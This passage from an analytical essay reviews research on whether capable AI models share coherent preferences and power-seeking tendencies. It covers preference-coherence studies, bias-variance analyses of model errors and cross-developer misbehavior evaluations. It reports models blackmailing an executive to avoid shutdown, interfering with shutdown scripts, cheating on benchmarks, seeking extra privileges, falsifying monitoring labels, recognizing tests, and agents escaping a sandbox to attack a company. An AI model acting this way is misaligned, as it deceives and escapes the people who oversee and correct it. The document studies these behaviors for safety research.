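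Someone with no preference between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo has incomplete preferences, but would still give an answer if forced to choose. This affects some of Mazeika and colleagues' results, such as their inference that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether such rankings depend on the format. Models rated lives in different countries more uniformly on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries appeared when the researchers removed the midpoint.

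Researchers also disagree about how to interpret models that pick option A whichever outcome it contains. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Counting such answers as a 50–50 preference made their utility models much better at predicting choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that preference cycles caused by a bias toward one position are still incoherent. The interpretation affects how strongly coherence appears to increase with capability.

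### Replications from 2026

In the largest new test of the trend, Wang and colleagues had 20 models from 10 providers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models were given two questions, mostly from Quora, and picked which to answer. Preference cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, and preferences became stronger. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation only to −0.60. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks, such as those of an engineer or a real-estate agent. With the biased models excluded, the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance among the 13 remaining models.

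Models agreed less as the tasks became more like real work. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for question types and 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of professional work. The models diverged further when Wang and colleagues gave them tools and free time. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So models may act less alike than their stated preferences suggest.

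*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a follow-up by Ren and colleagues in which coherence again appeared to rise with scale. But Ren also worked on the original study, so the follow-up is less independent than Wang and colleagues' work.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that translating the questions, rewording them or placing them among software logs made little difference. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no such task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

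The relative sizes of the utilities varied more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. An agent needs only the order of the utilities to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but it needs these ratios to choose between gambles. Suppose an agent assigns the status quo a utility of 0 and values a cure twice as much as a kayak. It is then indifferent between a guaranteed kayak and a 50% chance of the cure. If a change of context makes the cure worth four times as much as the kayak, the agent takes the gamble.

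The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context, and the least capable, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if capability made preferences more stable. One of Sonnet's changes concerned control over AI, where preventing changes to an AI's values was compared with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Sonnet ranked preventing the changes higher for six regions in a school essay, two in a video script, and none in the other contexts.

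These results partly answer the four questions. The candidate members are chat models above a modest level of capability, and they share a broad order of preference among very different outcomes. Language, wording and option labels have little effect on this order. Finer choices depend on whether the model reasons first and what job it is doing. Nobody has isolated the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in their data and post-training.

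### Whether stated preferences predict action

Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' stated preferences and their open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But choosing a painting in conversation is still close to stating a preference.

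*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested behavior further removed from the original question. It measured five models' preferences among 72 entities that a user might donate to. The models' donation advice closely followed these preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice when the choice involved entities they ranked low.

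The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to do a task well. The researchers told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models answered reading questions more accurately for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On complex, multi-step tasks, preferences had no detectable effect.

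In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the same idea with essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome had been offered preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

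When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had not been doing their best without it. A utility maximizer might work equally hard for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes because it does its best for anything it considers better than nothing, but that explanation doesn't fit these models. However, when winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work with no such consequence only 40.5% of the time. The models seem to have responded to a clear difference between harmful and harmless outcomes, but not to the finer differences in their fitted utilities.

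Stated preferences can also understate how selfishly a model will act. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated priorities with their choices in three games that set an individual's payoff against the common good. When the models were not told to play a particular character, they favored their own payoffs more than their stated concern for others and the environment predicted. The aversion to coercive power that Mazeika and colleagues measured is also a stated preference, so a model could express it, sincerely or not, and still use such power when a task rewarded it.

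## Whether more capable models make more consistent errors

A model can state consistent preferences and still do erratic work. Researchers can test for coherence in the work by giving a model the same task many times and comparing its failures. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, whereas a system without a stable goal should fail in different ways. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argues that most failures will be erratic even in very capable systems. If he is right, greater capability would not make AI systems resemble an expected-utility maximizer. That would be a serious problem for the universality reply, which depends on AI systems and the maximizer belonging to the same class.

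### A survey of animals, people, organizations and models

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) first proposed this as the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it by surveying 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, who did not know the hypothesis. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked it by coherence. He asked this second group to judge how well an entity's behavior could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

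The second group tended to give low coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered intelligent. This was true of living creatures, organizations and AI models. AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The survey offers rare evidence from outside neural networks, which matters because a class of capable optimizers would presumably include people and companies. But it measured only opinions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive rather than definitive. He also notes that people may judge a clever animal incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing.

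Readers on LessWrong, replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested that the raters were judging simplicity rather than coherence. One reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, yet it seems coherent because a simple description covers almost everything it does. The same reader suspected that the choice of organizations had produced part of the trend. Organizations that are neither clever nor well coordinated seldom become famous, so famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organizations in general.

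Other critics said that the trend would not be reassuring even if it were real. They noted that people, who are less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, still kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that the US Congress, one of the least coherent organizations in the survey, would probably still pursue useful intermediate goals if it could achieve almost anything it wanted.

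Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this objection. He suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, effective capability still rises fivefold. So a system could be dangerous even if the hot mess theory is true of it and it is poorly described as an expected-utility maximizer.

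### Separating bias from variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed faults in software, and answered questions about matters such as being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task and split the error into two parts:

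error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that makes the same mistakes every time.

In the software tasks, each automatic test of the model's code either passes or fails. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes a test with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p. The bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error.

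| Performance on ten questions | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on eight, always wrong on two | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time on each | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Right 95% of the time on each | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

The model in the last row makes the fewest errors and has the highest error-incoherence. When a model has the same chance of getting each question right, this score equals its accuracy, so it rises as the model improves. More generally, the score is the chance that a model would succeed on another try at one of its failures, picked at random. The multiple-choice results use a different formula based on logarithms, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with squared error.

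*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objects to this definition because a model that almost never goes wrong can count as highly incoherent if its bias is even smaller than its variance. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be less worrying, because any bad behavior would be unlikely to stay consistent across copies of the model or over time. Another of the researchers conceded in the same discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

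Bias can also come from a factual error rather than a wrong goal. A model that has learned the wrong boiling point for ethanol, for example, will miss the same chemistry question every time. Variance, meanwhile, is sometimes useful. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in games such as rock-paper-scissors is to randomize, because a player who always chose rock would soon lose.

### Longer reasoning and more erratic errors

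Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that a model's errors become less consistent as it reasons for longer or takes more actions. They sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and its errors were less consistent on the questions with longer reasoning. In the Qwen3 family, this relationship was almost the same at every size, although the larger models were more accurate. The relationship varied more between families, so the study does not show that a model's design and training are irrelevant.

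How the score is calculated does not explain this rise. Models reasoned longer about harder questions and got fewer of them right. If accuracy were the same on every question within a group, lower accuracy would have reduced the score.

Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example for its high variance, so it isn't typical. Still, an agent that valued its own survival as the theory predicts would have a settled answer, even if it lied about it.

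To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, though accuracy was similar in both.

Critics have suggested that longer attempts might instead vary more because of the question, whichever model is answering. A short argument may make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long one could make a case for any of them. A model might also reason longer because it is undecided, and its indecision would then explain both the length of its reasoning and the variety of its answers.

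The most direct way to test whether reasoning causes the inconsistency is to vary how much a model reasons, which Hägele and colleagues did by changing the models' reasoning budgets. Larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a larger budget may help a model go back and correct its mistakes. Long reasoning is therefore a good sign that errors will be erratic, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them erratic.

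Averaging several attempts has a larger effect. It leaves bias unchanged and divides variance by the number of attempts. For the model in the table that is right 80% of the time, averaging four attempts reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the error-incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls as predicted for o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 attempts. An agent often can't try again after acting, since a deleted file may be unrecoverable. But a developer could have several copies of a model vote before any of them acts, which could make the group more consistent than any one copy.

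Another criticism is that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes customer records that it had orders to keep. It may have lost track of the order after hours of work, never checked which database it was using, or understood the situation and prioritized something else. Researchers could test for the first cause by repeating the order just before the decision, and for the second by giving the agent an explicit chance to gather information. If most of the inconsistency on long tasks came from forgotten orders, it would be better evidence about the model's memory than about its goals. Hägele and colleagues did not separate these causes, and they describe studying incoherent behavior in more natural settings as an important open problem.

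### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

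Suppose, with invented numbers, that bias² and variance are equal in a small model, and that every tenfold increase in size cuts bias² to a quarter of its previous value and variance to a half. Over two such increases, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. Variance itself falls by three-quarters, so the larger model is more consistent by any ordinary standard.

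A defender of idealized agents can therefore accept this result, because convergence on consistent behavior requires variance to approach zero, but not to fall faster than bias. The slow fall in variance on hard questions is more of a problem, because convergence could take a very long time on the tasks that matter most.

The trend on easy questions also calls for some caution, because Hägele and colleagues assume that all the official answers are correct. If a few are wrong, a strong model that gives the true answer every time will be marked wrong every time, which counts as a consistent error. As the model's real mistakes disappeared, these false errors would make up more of the total, and its errors would seem more consistent.

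According to the LessWrong critique, the paper emphasizes the results that fit its thesis. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the paper's three main comparisons show error-incoherence rising with intelligence, but those two are the survey and an experiment with small networks on an artificial task. The results for actual language models are mixed, so I think the critique is right on this point. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

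*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a clearer trend using a different measure. The paper compares the probabilities that a model and a stronger model give to the same word, and splits the squared difference into bias and variance. The variance share grew from 31% in models with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in models with 14 billion. But this variance concerns single words, so a model could have a lot of it and still reach the same conclusion every time.

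### Networks that imitate an optimizer

In their experiment with small networks, Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model learns which goal to pursue before it learns to pursue it reliably. They used a simple optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley. The valley curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the optimizer can easily overshoot. They recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and trained transformers to predict each step from the current position. The transformers wrote the numbers digit by digit, as a language model would.

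The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each trained network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions throughout. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, the bias in their final positions fell much faster than the variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps toward it.

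This supports the hot mess theory in a very limited setting. The networks always chose their most likely digit, so the variance came from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem. More importantly, the training data showed the right objective at every step, so the experiment can't measure how often training teaches a model the wrong one. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun learned the wrong objective because two goals earned the same reward during training. It failed consistently, so its failures would count mostly as bias.

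Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They believe the targets in their tasks matched what they wanted from the models, and they expect bias to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing. They therefore recommend focusing relatively more on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

Another objection in the critique is that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which hide their goals until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true once the model acts on its goal. During a test, however, it might cooperate fully, and then its only errors would be unintentional and could be as random as any other model's.

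### Dynamical systems and optimizers

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect erratic behavior. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as the weather. A language model is one too, because each word it writes changes the text from which it chooses the next. An optimizer is a special case that keeps moving toward the same outcome. Developers have to train a language model both to act as an optimizer and to pursue the right outcome. It is unclear which of these two properties will be more robust as models grow.

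The paper observes that optimizers of a fixed objective have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. The accompanying blog post adds that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Small random errors also tend to build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

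The critique's reply, in a passage written by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, is that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training has produced both. Developers don't choose systems at random, and they work hard to build models that can complete long and difficult tasks. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, since every such property takes work. He added that companies try to reduce total errors but put no meaningful pressure on how those errors divide into bias and variance.

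I think training that rewards a model for success might remove variance more easily than bias. Developers can reinforce a successful method that the model finds one time in five, but they have little to reinforce if the model fails every time.

The argument from dynamical systems has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorems, although it supports the opposite conclusion. Both rely on counting possibilities, but training selects from those possibilities very unevenly. We can infer from the count that developers will have to work to get a property, but not whether they will succeed.

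### Consistency across attempts and within one

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency without dividing by the error. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When the success rate rises from 80% to 95%, outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, but error-incoherence also rises, from 0.8 to 0.95. A model can therefore become more consistent in its results while its remaining errors become less consistent.

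Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to small changes, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The score improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose considerably. This is better evidence against rapid convergence than a rise in error-incoherence is, because higher accuracy doesn't automatically worsen the reliability score.

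An agent can also be consistent within a single attempt, even if it behaves differently on the next. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, applies several separate checks to each task. For most of the 15 models in the study, failed checks were concentrated in a few attempts rather than spread evenly. After the researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still showed this pattern on easy and intermediate tasks. The researchers attribute it to agents misunderstanding a whole task rather than making isolated slips. An agent that misunderstood its task differently each time would have high error-incoherence, but it could still do a great deal of damage in a single attempt if it persistently acted on its misunderstanding.

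## Misbehavior tests run on models from different developers

A model that behaves consistently may still break the rules when that would help it. Researchers test for this by giving models from many companies the same scenario, in which misbehavior would help a model finish its job or avoid shutdown. If the models respond alike, they may share a tendency that comes with capability. Widely different responses mean that something developers control must matter, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

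### Blackmail and shutdown tests from 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the design. Each model had a routine business goal and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal.

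Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Chin writes that most of the 16 models showed blackmail, corporate spying or something similar. The behavior was therefore not limited to one developer's models, although models that share a behavior can differ greatly in how often they show it. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made such behavior less common but did not eliminate it.

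Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler test of shutdown in May and October 2025. Models solved a series of math problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, but in only 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions.

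In October, Palisade strengthened the instruction so that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell, but most models still resisted sometimes, and Grok 4 interfered with shutdown about 90% of the time. Mao reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with resistance rates as high as 97%, and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that resisted.

A fixed drive to survive does not easily explain the drop from 79 runs to 7. The drop better fits a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task unless instructed otherwise. In 2024, Apollo Research saw a similar effect in OpenAI's o1, which tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of tests when urged to pursue its goal and in less than 1% when not. However, Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which should make no difference to a model whose only goal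 is to solve its math problems.

The power-seeking theorems are about many possible goals, whereas in these tests the researchers gave the model one goal and arranged for shutdown to interfere with it. A high rate of misbehavior shows that a model will act harmfully to pursue a goal it has been given, but not how often training produces goals that would lead a model to do so without such a setup.

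### Cheating by models released in 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's blackmail evaluation, meaning the model never blackmailed anyone in the scenario. More recent comparisons of different developers' models have mostly measured cheating instead.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating while testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. The models had to hack a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview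 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training substantially shape the behavior, but five models from two companies are a small sample for either conclusion.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

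| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, whereas in AISI's tests the highest was less than twice the lowest. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing a model's developer is not enough to predict how often it cheats.

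Cheating on a task is not the same as seeking power. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This harmed the other team but gave the agent no additional resources or options. Some of the cheating that AISI saw comes closer to power-seeking, because the models tried to gain extra privileges on computers, including the ones they were running on. Cheating may also be an early sign of worse behavior. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

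### How training changes the rates

Gray Swan's comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash may also differ in size, data and design. A better test is to train copies of one model in different ways. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

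| Additional training | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more discussion of ethical reasons | 3% |
| A set of those examples about three times as large | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples that closely matched the test and always showed the right action helped only slightly, but examples that also explained the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice in the last row resembled the test much less, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain. But it worked as well as the large set of matching examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better in a broader set of automated audits.

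In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a test with four versions of a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through reinforcement learning.

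Every row of the table starts from the same model, so neither architecture nor general capability can explain the differences. This is much stronger evidence that post-training matters than any difference between two companies' products. But it comes from a single company, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models.

Another way to study training is to test one model at successive stages. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that He et al. (2025) built to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals than other training does. A second AI model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning,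 such as planning to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behavior.

After the model had learned from example answers, 25.0% of its responses showed such reasoning. The rate rose to 38.2% after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, much as in human-feedback training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding. The rate reached 46.1% early in this stage but fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% after learning from example answers to 22.4% at the end of the last stage.

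So a researcher who stopped at step 200 of the reinforcement learning would have concluded that it encourages instrumental reasoning, and one who tested only the finished model would have concluded the opposite. Palisade's researchers have suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in math and coding may teach them to work around obstacles, including shutdown. OLMo's final score doesn't support this suggestion, but doesn't refute it either, because the tasks measure what a model writes rather than what it does with tools.

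The exact rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, this limit may have cut off more of their answers before they reached a plan, lowering the final score.

### A common tendency or a product of training

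Models could share a tendency without misbehaving equally often. They might all misbehave more when it is more useful, but have different baseline rates because of their training. Two studies offer some evidence for this. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all cheated less at chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer when they had a workable alternative. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested models in seven scenarios with files and simulated services. It found low rates of power-seeking and similar behavior overall, but the rates depended on whether the behavior was useful for the task.

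Models also tend to respond to instructions in the same direction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the instructions didn't warn against cheating, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed what they must not do and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, but each had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one more run with cheating would raise a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

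We would expect this pattern from systems that plan toward an assigned goal, whatever company trained them. But we would also expect it from a reasonably shrewd employee, so it is weak evidence that the models belong in the same class as the expected-utility maximizer. A maximizer whose only goal was its assigned task would cheat whenever cheating improved its chances. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, so either it is not a maximizer or it also gives weight to following the rules. In the latter case, we could not predict its behavior without knowing what values it learned in training.

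A defender of the common tendency can reply that training hides it rather than removing it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its tests, the model almost stopped blackmailing in the tests. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Chin goes further and argues that whenever developers suppress one symptom, the underlying motive to defend a goal will reappear in another form.

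The misbehavior of newer models only partly fits this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from 2026, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Helping a customer commit fraud does not protect a model's goals or gain it any resources. The falsified labels are better evidence for Chin's view. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of July 2026* (2026) reports that judges based on Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behavior they endorsed, which resembles the goal protection that Omohundro predicted.

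On the whole, the evidence favors treating post-training as a relevant variable, because changing it alone moved one model's misbehavior rate from 22% to about 1%. Omohundro's argument allows for this, but the result limits what a universality claim can predict. If two equally capable models can behave this differently, knowing only that a new model is highly capable isn't enough to predict how often it will misbehave.

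The tests are weaker evidence about architecture. They compare language models, most of which probably have broadly similar designs, so misbehavior shared by these models can't show that architecture is irrelevant.

### Artificial scenarios and models that recognize tests

A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the company's blackmail scenario was meant to produce results striking enough to make the risk real to policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). The scenario was deliberately atypical. It removed the acceptable options and left a harmful one in plain view, so the 96% rate shows what a model can do under pressure but not how often that pressure arises. Anthropic had not seen this kind of blackmail in actual use.

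Models may also notice that a scenario is artificial. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning indicated it believed the situation was real. A model that spots a safety test may behave better than usual, so a low misbehavior score could partly reflect skill at recognizing tests. Build Fast with AI's *Anthropic Reveals Claude's Hidden Reasoning* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which Claude silently suspected a test in up to 26% of benchmark interactions.

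But artificiality can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent self-preservation came from playing a learned role rather than from calculating that staying on would help achieve a goal. Playing along with the fiction could worsen a model's score, while recognizing a test could improve it. Comparing models from different developers can't separate these effects from differences in how the models would behave outside a test.

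Still, a model that believes it is in an exercise can be wrong. During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies they mistook for simulations. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

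### Whether current models are capable enough to count

A defender of the theory can discount all of these rates on the grounds that the theory concerns much more capable systems. Palisade's researchers said in 2025 that models at the time could not plan independently well enough to protect themselves in any meaningful way. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk.

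The attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply as it applies to short-term means to an end. The agents gained unauthorized access and coordinated with one another because this would help them score well on a benchmark. But nothing in the reports suggests that they sought lasting power. More capable models might see uses for such power that current ones overlook, and today's post-training might then no longer hold them back.

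If current models are too weak for their good behavior to count against the theory, their bad behavior can't count in its favor either. A defender who dismisses GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% for this reason must also disregard Claude Opus 4's 96%, unless an independent measure of capability puts the older model inside the class and the newer one outside it.

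## Similarity caused by shared training data and shared ancestry

Capability is only one possible reason that models from different companies behave alike. Their developers also train them on much of the same internet text, use one model's outputs to train another, and mostly build transformers. If these shared origins explain the similarity, a system with different origins might behave differently no matter how capable it became.

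### Common descent, convergent evolution and Galton's problem

Biologists distinguish two reasons why species resemble one another, common descent and convergent evolution. Cats and horses both have hair because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor lacked such eyes, because both lineages faced the problem of forming an image from light. The thousands of mammal species with hair therefore count as one case of hair evolving, while octopus and vertebrate eyes count as two cases of such eyes evolving.

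Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in more than 300 societies and inferred general laws from the customs that occurred together. Francis Galton objected that some societies might have copied their customs from neighbors or inherited them from a common source, in which case Tylor would have had far fewer independent cases than societies. This difficulty is now known as Galton's problem.

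A standard formula gives an idea of how much it can matter. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent cases. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study covered 16 models. If the correlation between them were 0.5, an invented figure, they would count as about 1.9 independent models, and adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.

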